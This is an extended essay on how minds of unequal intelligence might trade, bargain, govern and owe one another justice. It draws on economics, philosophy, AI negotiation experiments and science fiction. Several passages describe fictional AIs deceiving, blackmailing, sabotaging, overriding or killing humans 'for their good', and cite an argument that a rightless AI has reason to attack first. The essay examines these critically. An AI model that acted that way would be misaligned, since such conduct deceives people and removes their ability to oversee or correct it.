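Yudkowsky objects that a trading partner can be useful but worth less than the resources it occupies. European settlers in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans on a large scale but still took most of their land.

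Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and some people infer that a superintelligence collecting the rest would leave Earth its share. He answers that the billionaire Bernard Arnault could just as easily spare $77 of his $170 billion, but does not give it to anyone who asks. People could buy the sunlight only if what they made with it was worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same light, and he thinks that would be odd.

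His argument assumes that the superintelligence always has a use for more energy and does not care about people. If it cared even slightly, there would be good reason to expect it to leave Earth's sunlight alone, because it would give up very little energy by doing so. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what such a mind would want. Whether it would have duties to people with nothing to offer it is a separate question.

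Ricardo's theorem compares trading with working alone, but a stronger mind might also be able to steal. If it could force the weaker mind to make chairs, it would need to supply only the guards. Peace would then depend on how the resources needed to use force compared with the gains from trade.

Suppose that people's land is worth 1,000 to a stronger mind, that seizing it would cost 500 in fighting, and that trade with people brings in 30 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the trade is worth 600 today, while seizing the land would yield a profit of 500, so the stronger mind does better to keep the peace. A wider capability gap can make people both easier to defeat and less useful as trading partners. If fighting then costs 50 and trade brings in 5 a year, peace is worth 100 and seizure 950, so the stronger mind does better to seize the land.

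### Law as protection

Robin Hanson suggested that shared law could protect people regardless of how useful they are. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that people should worry less about whether robots share their values and more about whether the two share a system of law. Stronger minds would need property law to settle disputes with one another. If they robbed the weakest owners, the other owners might reasonably fear being robbed next.

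In the second case above, suppose a thousand stronger minds could seize the land together and gain about 1 each. If each mind owned property worth 500, and the seizure raised that mind's chance of being robbed by one percentage point, it would lose an expected 5 and should oppose the plan.

This works only if the stronger minds see the robbery as a precedent that could affect them. Law in the American South before the Civil War protected slave owners' property well, and counted the people they enslaved as part of it. Stronger minds might draw a similar line between themselves and humans. The line would be harder to hold if there were minds at every level, because those just above it would have reason to fear that it might move up.

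In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider how law might keep the peace before machines become so strong. They begin with AI systems that have their own goals but no legal rights. People can switch off such a system at any time, and it cannot own what it earns, so it has a reason to attack first. People can see this, so they have a reason to shut it down before it does. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to war. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then profit from a long series of deals, which a war would end.

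The proposal needs courts that can enforce contracts against both sides, and trade valuable enough that neither wants to lose it, so it would help most while the capability gap is moderate. After wages collapse, legal rights might still protect people who own land or shares, since they could live on the rent or dividends. Those rights would do much less for people who had only their labour to sell, like the beggars in the question that gives Kress's *Beggars in Spain* its title.

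### When AI agents bargain for people

When unequal minds trade, they also bargain over the price. In the chair example, a price of two proofs leaves most of the gain with the stronger mind, and a price of nine leaves most of it with the weaker one. Researchers have recently tested who gets the better price by having AI models of different strengths negotiate for people.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a market among 69 employees of the company, which makes the Claude models. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, then an AI agent with a budget of $100 did all the bargaining for them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

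Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so each difference was 12 or 13 per cent. A Haiku agent sold one broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

Participants represented by Haiku, the weaker model, hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This difference could easily be chance, but a group of 28 is also too small to reveal a modest preference. Nobody lost money to a stronger model, because the only deals participants carried out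 came from a run in which everyone had Opus. In the mixed runs they were judging hypothetical deals, and they might have looked harder if their own money had been at stake.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment with books, the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. The market's main weakness was that the agents had too little information about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent predicted which of two books its owner preferred with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

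In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated bargaining over cars, electronics and houses. A strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with three weaker models and with a copy of itself. Compared with deals between the two copies, weak sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average, and the worst received 14 per cent less. Weak buyers paid only 1 to 2 per cent more. One likely reason is that both sides knew the retail price. Two strong agents agreed on a discount of about 6 per cent, so a weak buyer who got no discount would have paid only slightly more, while a weak seller could be pushed much further down towards the wholesale price.

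Weaker models also made obvious mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main tests, agreed to spend more than its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed their budgets and then paid more than the retail price. The simulation had no human clients who could notice these losses, and the models are now old.

Among more recent models, a negotiator's share of the gains from trade depends on more than its strength. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the strongest never did. Replacing an OpenAI buyer with a weaker OpenAI model cut the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Between companies,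 strength was a poor predictor of a model's share. Alibaba's best model was very capable but kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

The largest influence in their experiment was how patient the instructions told each agent to be. This agrees with a standard theory of bargaining that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay reduces its value to them. If the first party values a pound in the next round at *a* pounds now, and the second values it at *b*, the first to propose receives

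(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

of the total. If both values are 0.9, the first party gets about 53 per cent. If the second party is more patient, with a value of 0.99, the first gets only 9 per cent. In this theory both parties reason perfectly, so the more intelligent one has no advantage unless it is also more patient. A very fast mind might be the less patient of the two if it found the weaker mind's pauses costly, though it could use them to do other work.

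The manner an agent is told to adopt may also affect its results. In a large competition among AI negotiators, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that agents with warm instructions did well overall, while dominant ones claimed more of the value in the deals they made. In Anthropic's market, however, aggressive instructions had only a weak effect. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment in which people wrote the instructions for their own agents, and the results varied more than when people bargained directly. Differences between people may therefore persist even if everyone can use the same model.

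A weaker mind could still protect itself by hiring a strong agent, as people now hire lawyers. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. But the client may struggle to tell whether the agent has tried hard enough. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and a client who saw only the final price would not know that a lower one had been possible.

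## Government by the more intelligent, and what they owe the rest

A client can dismiss an AI agent suspected of bargaining badly, but a government is harder to dismiss, and it makes decisions even for people who never asked it to. Many thinkers have still held that the wisest should govern, whether or not everyone agrees. Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. Guardianship is government of the weaker by the stronger for the good of the weaker. Among humans, philosophers often call it epistocracy, which Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* defines as rule by those who know best.

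The argument for guardianship is short:

1. Some minds know better than others what is good for everyone.
2. Those who know better should govern.
3. Therefore those minds should govern.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out a version that begins one step earlier, with the claim that political questions have true answers. Some democrats deny this, and others reply that ordinary people know the answers as well as any elite does. The second reply is hard to defend if the capability gap is wide. A much stronger mind would certainly know better than a town's residents which roads flood, though they might reasonably doubt that it knows whether the average ambulance journey matters more than the worst one.

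A mind can also know what is good for people without wanting it for them, just as a poisoner may know a great deal about medicine. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the more intelligent minds are benevolent.

### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels show guardianship in its most favourable form, because Banks assumes that the guardians are benevolent. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society of thirty trillion people with no poverty and no compulsory work. Its most intelligent members are machines called Minds. A Mind runs a starship as a brain runs a body, and the humans on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Most people live on artificial habitats, mainly Orbitals, which are rings in space that can each hold perhaps 50 billion inhabitants. An AI at the centre of the ring, often a Mind, runs or helps to run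 its transport, factories, communications and library.

Humans still vote. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and everyone with a reasonable claim to be affected, human or machine, has one vote. When the Culture had to decide whether to fight the Idiran War, its ships and habitats voted separately. The minority, known as the Peace faction, declared itself neutral, and much of it never rejoined. But machines usually carry out the results of ballots, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Passengers on a ship can suggest a detour to watch a supernova, and according to Banks, even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

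A Mind on a full Orbital would have one vote among 50 billion, but it has much more power than its vote gives it, because it maintains the systems that keep everyone alive and operates the network through which people learn about the issues. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says the Minds govern the worlds where the Culture's citizens live. Elsewhere in his own essay, Banks argues that a good planned economy needs the public's "decisive participation" in setting its goals and designing its plans, which seems to be much more influence than a liaison officer has.

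Banks's novel *The Player of Games* (1988) is about a human whom the Minds steer for good ends. Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored. A drone, a less powerful kind of AI, tempts him to cheat in a match, then threatens to expose him unless he helps it regain its place in the Culture's secret service. Gurgeh therefore accepts a mission to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that chooses its rulers through an immensely complicated game. He beats the emperor, and the empire collapses. He learns only afterwards that the Culture had planned this, and the reader discovers that the blackmailing drone was part of the plan.

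The empire's victims presumably benefit. An honest request might have failed, because Gurgeh could have refused, or played worse if he had known how much depended on him. A guardian who cares only about good results therefore has a reason to deceive the people it governs whenever deception works better than explanation. The Minds manipulate Gurgeh by the test given earlier, since their plan depends on his not understanding it.

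### Guardians in Asimov, Williamson and Aldiss

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. Small faults appear, such as 20,000 tons of surplus steel and a two-month delay on a canal in Mexico. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that opponents of the Machines have been ignoring their advice, and that the Machines foresaw this and allowed for it. The Machines cause just enough economic trouble to move these opponents out of influential jobs. She believes they do not explain themselves because the truth would hurt people's pride. She adds that only the Machines now know what the ultimate good of humanity requires.

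Calvin may be right, but nobody in the story can test her theory. If the Machines were merely making mistakes, people would see the same surplus of steel and the same late canal. People who cannot follow their government's reasons would have trouble telling whether it was very good or slightly incompetent.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the guardians' purpose is explicit. Robots called humanoids arrive in an American town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Since people can hurt themselves by driving, cooking or using tools, the humanoids take over these tasks and forbid people to do them. They also regard unhappiness as harm and treat it with drugs or brain surgery. When their inventor tries to stop them, they operate on him, and he wakes up believing he never invented them. Underhill, the main character, sees this and hurriedly assures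 them he is very happy.

The humanoids are experts on how people get hurt. They fail as guardians because their directive omits everything people value besides safety, such as skill or adventure. More intelligence would only help them remove risks more thoroughly. Even a benevolent government that knows all the facts can therefore do great damage if it has an incomplete account of what is good for people.

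The AIs in Brian Aldiss's "Neanderthal Planet" have little interest in governing anyone. They keep the 19,940 remaining humans on a reserve and ignore them unless they wander off it. After questioning an escaped writer about one of his stories, the AIs disappear. The writer thinks habits picked up from humans, including using names and humanlike bodies, had held them back. Guardianship requires the stronger minds to want the job, and minds that found human problems dull might not. Banks deals with this by supposing that AIs design new AIs to enjoy experience and understanding, though that would not guarantee an interest in humans.

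### Knowing best and being the boss

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political answers are true and that some people know them better than others. He rejects the argument for guardianship because he denies that knowing better gives those people the right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of a dietitian who knows better than her brother-in-law what he should eat. Her knowledge does not entitle her to control his meals.

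The dietitian is an easy case because a bad diet mainly harms the person who eats it. People with poor eyesight are not allowed to drive because they could hurt others on the road. Most political decisions are more like driving than eating, since they affect people who would have chosen differently. Still, barring some people from driving does not give the best driver the right to decide where everyone goes.

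In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund grants that one person's authority over another can be justified, but says that "because I know best" does not justify it. Expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, meaning acceptable to every reasonable point of view, though not necessarily to every individual. If reasonable people could doubt that economists make the best political decisions, economists may not rule on that ground. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thinks the test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

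A much stronger mind would only partly pass Estlund's test. Once enough of its bridges had stood, no reasonable person would deny that it was better at designing them. But people could still reasonably doubt its judgement about what they should value, because they have no similar way to check it. This suggests that people should choose the goals and leave the methods to the stronger mind. That division is hard to maintain, because nearly every method has side effects. For example, someone who chooses between a cheap bridge that floods a village and an expensive one that does not is also choosing a goal.

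The philosopher Jason Brennan avoids Estlund's objection by turning the premise around. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports his view that one need only claim that incompetent people should not have power over others, not that experts should rule. A defendant could likewise object to a jury that had slept through the trial. Applied to unequal minds, this would be a reason to keep humans from deciding what happens to Minds, but it would not justify giving Minds power over humans. The result also depends on what counts as competence. If stronger minds made society more complicated, competent voters could become incompetent without becoming less intelligent.

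Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote another of Estlund's objections to epistocracy, that it subjects some people to others "formally and permanently", while majority rule subjects a different minority to the majority in each decision. They respond that this may be a good defence of direct democracy, but that in most democracies a few elected representatives make the decisions. Those representatives, however, are former voters whom other voters can remove. No human could stand for election as a Mind, so people under the Minds would have a permanent class of rulers even if they could remove individual Minds.

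### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the Culture even if its Minds never interfered with anyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. He calls being subject to such power "domination". A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but he is still dominated, because the master could stop him at any time. He also has a reason to flatter the master. Pettit later suggested testing for domination by asking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Passengers whose ship only pretends to listen to them would probably fail this test.

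In 2017, the philosopher Thomas Simpson objected that this standard is impossible to meet, because any sufficiently large group could overpower any individual if its members agreed to, so everybody is always dominated. Pettit's defenders can answer that a mob has to organise first, which laws and police make difficult. This answer is less reassuring about a Mind, which could overpower people without anybody's agreement.

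Simpson's objection becomes more serious if the capability gap is very wide. If a mind on the far side of the galaxy could come and rule Earth whenever it liked, it would dominate Earth even if it had never heard of it, and could stop dominating it only by weakening itself. A standard with degrees would be more useful to people living near stronger minds. It could measure, for example, how much a stronger mind would lose by interfering and how soon anyone would notice.

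### Exit, abundance and consent

Defenders of the Culture can point out that its citizens may leave, though only under certain conditions. A person who renounces the Culture loses its technology, and Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, supervises the move so that the newcomer does not start with too great an advantage. Contact also keeps the option of interfering later. These conditions protect the new neighbours from someone who wants to be their god-emperor, but they also keep everyone who leaves within the Culture's power.

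The ability to leave protects people better from a bad ruler than from a policy that all rulers share. A passenger who dislikes one ship can move to another, but moving won't help a passenger who dislikes being governed by Minds, because Minds run almost every ship. Banks argues that life in space favours freedom because a self-sufficient ship can break away more easily than a province can. This gives freedom to whoever can run the ship, which in the Culture is normally the Mind.

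Another defence is that the Culture has so much of everything that power hardly matters. It has no laws, and people who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. A murderer is followed by a drone for the rest of his life to prevent a second murder. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people would have no use for rules of property if nature supplied everything they wanted. But even unlimited goods would not let some citizens be at war while others in the same habitat were at peace. An appendix to Banks's *Consider Phlebas* puts the casualties of the Idiran War at more than 851 billion, so a great deal depended on who decided whether to go to war.

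The last defence is that people in the Culture consent to the arrangement. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, recalls a friend comparing the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand. She said that dogs of any breed released there revert to the same universal dog within a couple of generations. If societies drift into something like the Culture in this way, their members may never have chosen it over an alternative.

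Consent is good evidence for an arrangement only if people who objected could have refused. Underhill's statement that he is happy is worthless as evidence, since he would have said the same if he were miserable. Approval given later has a similar weakness. Adults often come to agree with rules their parents imposed, but the humanoids' inventor also comes to agree with the humanoids after they operate on him. A stronger mind that wanted its subjects' consent to count as evidence would have to leave their opinions alone, even when it could easily improve them.

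### Whether the weaker could bind the stronger

In 1741, Hume wrote that "force is always on the side of the governed". Rulers are few, and even a tyrant needs soldiers and tax collectors who are willing to obey. A Mind that runs the factories and the defences by itself does not need them. People could lose this check on their rulers by handing over one kind of work after another, without ever deciding to.

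Voting is a weak check on more intelligent rulers if they count the votes and carry out the result even when they lose. Refusing their advice may not work either, because Asimov's Machines predict who will refuse and adjust their plans. People could constrain such a planner only by doing something it had not expected.

A weaker party can sometimes catch a stronger one in a lie, as in the test with the two graphs, where the checker only had to keep a coin toss secret. But the weaker party may still be unable to do anything about the lie. Townspeople who proved that their ruler had broken a promise would still depend on the ruler to put it right, unless they had something the ruler needed or somebody as strong as the ruler took their side.

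The Culture uses its machines to check one another. The few AIs that turn out to be antisocial must choose between redesign, a more limited role and exile. This protects humans as long as most Minds disapprove of mistreating them. As with law between traders, the protection comes from the stronger minds' relations with each other. Weaker minds might be able to choose those relations in advance, if they built the first stronger minds and got the design right. After that, a rule would bind the stronger minds only if they accepted it or enforced it on one another.

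### Gentleness without justice

Hume considered what the stronger owe the weaker when the weaker cannot enforce anything in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of creatures living among people, rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would bind people to treat these creatures gently. But people would not owe them justice, and the creatures could have no property that people were obliged to respect.

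A homeowner's duties to a dog and to a lodger illustrate the difference. The owner ought to give the dog somewhere comfortable to sleep, but may move its bed at any time. The lodger has a right to the room, and can go to court if the owner takes it back early. If humans were the weak creatures, the stronger ones ought to give them comfortable homes, but would be free to move them at any time.

Hume's conclusion follows from his theory of what justice is for. He thought people adopt rules of property and promising because the rules are useful to everyone who follows them. Zagorac explains in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that this requires, among other conditions, a rough equality of power. If one side can take what it wants without fearing revenge, it gains nothing from agreeing to rules.

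One objection is that the theory gives people the least protection when they are most vulnerable. In 1990, the philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted two views of justice. On the first, people owe justice only to those who can contribute or do harm in return. On the second, they owe it to anyone with certain characteristics, such as the ability to reason or suffer. The first view would give severely disabled people who had nothing to offer no claim to justice, which most people find hard to accept.

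Hume also grants that the creatures feel resentment. To resent something is to regard it as a wrong, not just as bad luck, so these creatures understand what it is to suffer an injustice. It is odd to call their complaint mistaken because nobody has to fear it. A defender of Hume could reply that he was explaining how rules of justice arise, and never claimed the powerful would be admirable if they ignored complaints.

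The passage is also easy to abuse. Hume remarked that the superiority of Europeans over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in this position, and that Europeans then abandoned justice and even humanity, although his argument entitles the weaker creatures to gentleness. Chopra, in *Dehumanization As Prerequisite For Moral Failure*, connects the passage with dehumanisation. A group that wants another group's land has an incentive to believe that the owners are too inferior to have rights.

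Stronger minds might have the same incentive. Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights* similarly says that people's views on the moral status of animals are likely to be biased by an interest in eating them. More intelligence would help a mind see through bad arguments, but also construct better arguments for what it already wanted.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge discusses the Meta-Golden Rule, which he attributes to I. J. Good and paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors". Vinge found the idea wonderful but paradoxical, because it was so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it, and he noted that most of his friends did not believe in it.

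Vinge clearly remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s, but he could not find where Good had stated it and asked readers for help. It may have come from Good's 1964 talk "The Human Preserve" or one of his several related articles. It does not appear in *The Chief Entities* (Good 1980), which covers similar ground. The idea is much older. In *On Master and Slave*, the Roman philosopher Seneca advised a friend, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters."

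Seneca partly appealed to self-interest. He reminded his friend that political massacres had left one man of high rank a shepherd and another the caretaker of a cottage, and that anyone who despised slaves might become one. This is a good reason for masters to want a general custom of kindness, but a weaker reason for any particular master to be kind. If he were enslaved, he would be at the mercy of other masters, who might not know or care how he had treated his own slaves.

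Good suggests a different reason, that somebody still stronger may be watching. He guessed that at least a tenth of advanced civilisations achieve a planetary government, and that at least a tenth of those take care of their future. If a billion civilisations had arisen in the galaxy, at least ten million would then have survived. Good called the most advanced beings the Chief Entities and thought they might be keeping humanity in a kind of zoo, which he did not mind because "it is better to live on a preserve than in a jungle". He thought it strong evidence of their peacefulness that nobody had destroyed the Earth, though this would be equally well explained if they did not exist.

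A simple calculation shows how much kindness self-interest could support. Suppose a stronger mind believes it has a probability *s* of one day being at the mercy of a superior, and that a record of kindness would raise its chance of being spared by *r*. If being spared is worth everything it has, kindness is in its interest as long as it takes less than *s* × *r* of its resources. If *s* is 1 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent, the limit is a thousandth of its resources. That could easily support a comfortable reserve for humans, but not an equal share of the solar system.

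The calculation assumes that superiors reward kindness. A superior might regard kindness as waste, which would make *r* negative. It would also need a reason to reward kindness, either because it gains something by doing so or because it simply approves. Suppose five minds all know their order of strength. The strongest has no superior to impress, so it has no selfish reason to reward the second for being kind. The second therefore has no selfish reason to be kind to the third, and so on down to the weakest. This argument fails if no mind can be sure that it is the strongest, which is realistic in a large galaxy. Self-interest therefore supports the Meta-Golden Rule mainly when minds are uncertain about who else exists.

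Vinge suggested that if people managed to follow the rule, it might indicate how plausible such kindness is in this universe. On this view, kind treatment of animals would be one example of a powerful species being kind with little to gain, though it would not cause a stronger mind to be kind to people. Factory farming gives less reason to expect such kindness.

Following the rule can also cause harm when minds want different things. A mind that wants its superiors to correct its irrational attachments might start correcting everyone else's. In 1956, the lawyer Andrew Haley told a congress on space flight that the ordinary golden rule could fail with other kinds of beings for this reason. According to Time, he proposed "metalaw", which requires treating others as they want to be treated. This would protect people from the humanoids, who never ask whether anyone wants to take a risk. A stronger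 mind would still have to avoid shaping the wishes it had promised to respect.

### Whether greater minds would matter more

Stronger minds might also claim to matter more. A being's moral status determines how much its interests count and what others may do to it for someone else's benefit. Most people think we may sacrifice a mouse to save a child but may not sacrifice an adult. They often explain the difference by the adult's greater mental capacities. In 2009 the philosopher Jeff McMahan asked whether beings with much greater capacities than humans would therefore have a higher moral status. Anyone who ranks humans above mice because of their mental capacities needs a reason not to rank such beings above humans.

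Buchanan offered a reason in the same year, arguing that personhood is a threshold, which a being crosses when it can reason about what to do and hold itself and others accountable. Everyone above the threshold has equal status, just as everyone who passes a driving test has the same licence. He doubted that anyone could describe a further capacity that would create a higher level. But he warned that unenhanced people could lose some rights even if their status remained equal. If most people became far more capable, they might consider an ordinary adult incompetent to sign a contract, as people now consider a ten-year-old.

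Buchanan's inability to imagine a higher threshold is weak evidence against one. Mice cannot imagine accountability, and a weaker mind would be poorly placed to notice if it lacked something comparable. In 2013, the philosopher Thomas Douglas argued that Buchanan had not ruled out beings of higher status, nor shown that ordinary humans would be equally protected if such beings existed. It might become permissible to harm a human to save such a being, even when harming them to save another human would be wrong. Douglas responded that this need not make the overall distribution of protection worse, since the new beings would be better protected. Ordinary humans would still be less safe.

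Mental capacity may also be the wrong basis for status. If the ability to suffer is what counts, a dull mind in pain would have a strong claim, and a brilliant one that felt nothing would have none. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider whether some machines might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Maximising total well-being could then require giving them everything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that giving such machines 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent would achieve almost as much by that standard, and that in a very rich future the humans could still live extremely well.

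Even if more intelligent minds had a higher status, it would not follow that they should govern. Saving a child before a dog implies that the child has a stronger claim to be rescued, but not that the child should govern the dog.

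## Societies with many levels of intelligence

Some writers have imagined societies with many levels of intelligence rather than just two, where almost everybody is less intelligent than some neighbours and more intelligent than others. A mind at a middle level can carry messages between those above and below it, and it may hope to move up.

Four of these worlds separate levels of intelligence in different ways. In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a mind's intelligence depends on where it is in the galaxy. In Lem's *Golem XIV*, minds have to cross dangerous thresholds to become more intelligent. Speed and money divide the copied humans in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Orion's Arm, a shared fictional world, sorts minds into numbered grades.

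### The Zones of Thought

In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the laws of physics change with distance from the centre of the galaxy. Hardly any thought is possible in the Unthinking Depths around the centre. Earth lies in the next region out, the Slow Zone, where humans can think normally but truly intelligent machines do not work and nothing travels faster than light. Intelligent machines and faster-than-light travel are both possible in the Beyond, the next region, where many civilisations trade and argue over a network that cynics call the Net of a Million Lies. Machines work better in the High Beyond than in the Bottom of the Beyond, which is closer to the centre. The outermost region, the Transcend, is home to the Powers, minds that nobody in the Beyond can understand.

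A civilisation in the Beyond that becomes superintelligent moves to the Transcend and turns into a Power. Some Powers deal with the people below, but they usually fall silent within about ten years.

Damien Sullivan read the novel in economic terms in the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues. Civilisations in the High Beyond sell devices to those lower down, who pay in raw materials and art. The buyers could not make the devices even if they understood them, because their region does not allow the complex organisation this requires. Sullivan compared this to trade between the West and the rest of the world, where he thought trust and reliable contracts, rather than physics, determined which societies could sustain such organisation. On his reading, individuals in the High Beyond are much like those below but belong to better organisations. A few people from below move up, but the High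 Beyond spreads downwards only slowly.

The comparison leaves out the force that Western countries often used to get their raw materials. But Vinge's later novel *The Children of the Sky* (2011) supports Sullivan's point about individuals. Its children from the upper Beyond owed much of their ability to the tools around them. They are now stranded in the Slow Zone with a ship's computer that seems to them like a pocket calculator. They consider writing a program by hand work for small children and idiots, and they don't understand why the computer can't simply find a cure for a friend's disease. Some eventually rebel, mainly because they want their old machines back.

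Since intelligence depends on place, weaker minds can find some safety by moving inwards. In the first novel, researchers wake the Blight, a superintelligence in an old archive, because they think they can keep it isolated. It takes over much of the High Beyond through ordinary communication channels, while the survivors flee to the Bottom, where it is less capable. They defeat it with a device that extends the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years, which also wrecks thousands of innocent civilisations and kills trillions. Even then, the weaker side needs help from a stronger mind, because the knowledge to use the device came to one of the heroes from a Power.

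### Golem and Honest Annie

Lem's Golem XIV is a military computer that refuses to plan wars and ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures invited scientists. In Lem's *Instructions (for persons participating for the first time in conversations with GOLEM)*, the institute tells visitors that Golem thinks more than a million times faster than they do. It can compose an hour-long talk in a few seconds, then deliver it slowly. Golem usually devotes only a tenth to a hundredth of itself to a session, and it may ignore illogical remarks or leave without explanation.

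In its last lecture, Lem's Golem compares a growing mind to a balloon rising through layers of cloud. If someone could keep enlarging a human brain, its IQ would pass 200, 300 and 400 before entering a "zone of silence", where the brain could no longer work in its old way and could not yet work in a new one. A mind that came out above the zone would be of a different kind. Golem explains that evolution cannot carry a species through such a zone, because an animal paralysed halfway would die, but a machine can try by dividing itself in two so that one part rebuilds the other.

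A mind can't know beforehand whether its route through a zone leads to the next level or to a dead end, because only a mind already above the zone could work that out. Golem compares the next level to a club whose entrance fee is always more than the applicant has. Before its own crossing, Golem prepared a rescue program, and it discovered afterwards that the program could not have saved it. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, took a different route through the same zone and got stuck. Even a successful crossing may produce a kind of mind that can never cross the next zone, just as external skeletons have kept insects from developing much further.

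Honest Annie, a machine built after Golem, is one zone above it. *Rozum wyzwolony* (Owczarek, 2019) recounts that she cut herself off from the outside world after completing her education. She needs no electricity because she can release nuclear energy by thinking. Golem finds it about as hard to communicate with her as people do with Golem, and what she tells it adds nothing to its own guesses.

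Golem talks to people by working within their understanding of the world, which its own includes. Humans who use sign language with chimpanzees do something similar. The conversation is limited to what the weaker mind can already picture. A chimpanzee can recognise a human as a keeper, a runner or a juggler, but not as a priest or a mathematician. The narrator of the book's afterword adds that knowledge is worthless if it arrives too early, since alchemists who learned quantum mechanics could not have built a reactor. A patient teacher might have taught the alchemists the physics in between, but Golem does not offer to teach humans in this way.

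People can understand Golem a little because it stopped growing after the first zone. It waits there mainly because climbing is irreversible and each route rules out many others, and less because it wants to stay in touch with humans. A few hours after the lecture, both machines briefly draw extra power and then fall silent for good. Nobody finds out whether they reached a higher level or destroyed themselves.

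Before this, a secret group had tried to blow up both machines. The brakes of its truck jammed and its radio transmitter failed. Two members then caught meningitis, others suffered burns, and an explosion killed four more. The narrator suspects that Annie caused these accidents and thought about the plotters no more than a person thinks about flies, but he has no proof. Golem declines to use force even to disarm humanity. It argues that if it abolished nuclear weapons, people would make other weapons, and it would eventually have to ban every discovery.

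### Copied humans at different speeds

All the minds in Hanson's *The Age of Em* are human. An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, and Hanson expects most ems to be copied from fewer than a thousand people. Over a wide range of speeds, running an em twice as fast costs twice as much. He guesses a typical working em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human, and retired ems would run slowly to save money. Faster ems would have higher status. Managers would tend to run faster than their staff, so they could deal with many people in turn without keeping anyone waiting.

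In the 1998 debate, Vinge described fast copies of human minds as only weakly superhuman. Ems therefore don't have to cross a zone of silence to understand each other. A slow em could rise by moving to faster hardware, if it could pay the running costs or find an employer who would.

Slow ems would still have trouble keeping up with events. For a retired em at a thousandth of human speed, one subjective day would last 2.7 years. Hanson thinks the whole age of ems might last only a year or two, which such an em would experience as less than a day. Ordinary humans would be slow by em standards too. He expects them to live outside the em cities, mostly on income from investments, and to depend on ems continuing to respect their property.

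### Why fast minds live close together

Fast minds of any kind have a reason to live near each other. Let τ be a person's reaction time, about 0.1 second, and suppose that a shorter delay feels like no delay at all. A mind running *k* times as fast would notice any delay longer than τ/*k*. A question and its answer have to cover the distance *d* between two speakers twice, which takes at least 2*d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. The answer feels immediate only if 2*d*/*c* is no more than τ/*k*, which means

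*d* ≤ *c*τ / 2*k*.

| Speed relative to a human | An answer feels immediate within | Wait for an answer between London and New York | Wait for an answer from the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 15 km | 37 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times | 15 metres | 10 hours | 30 days |

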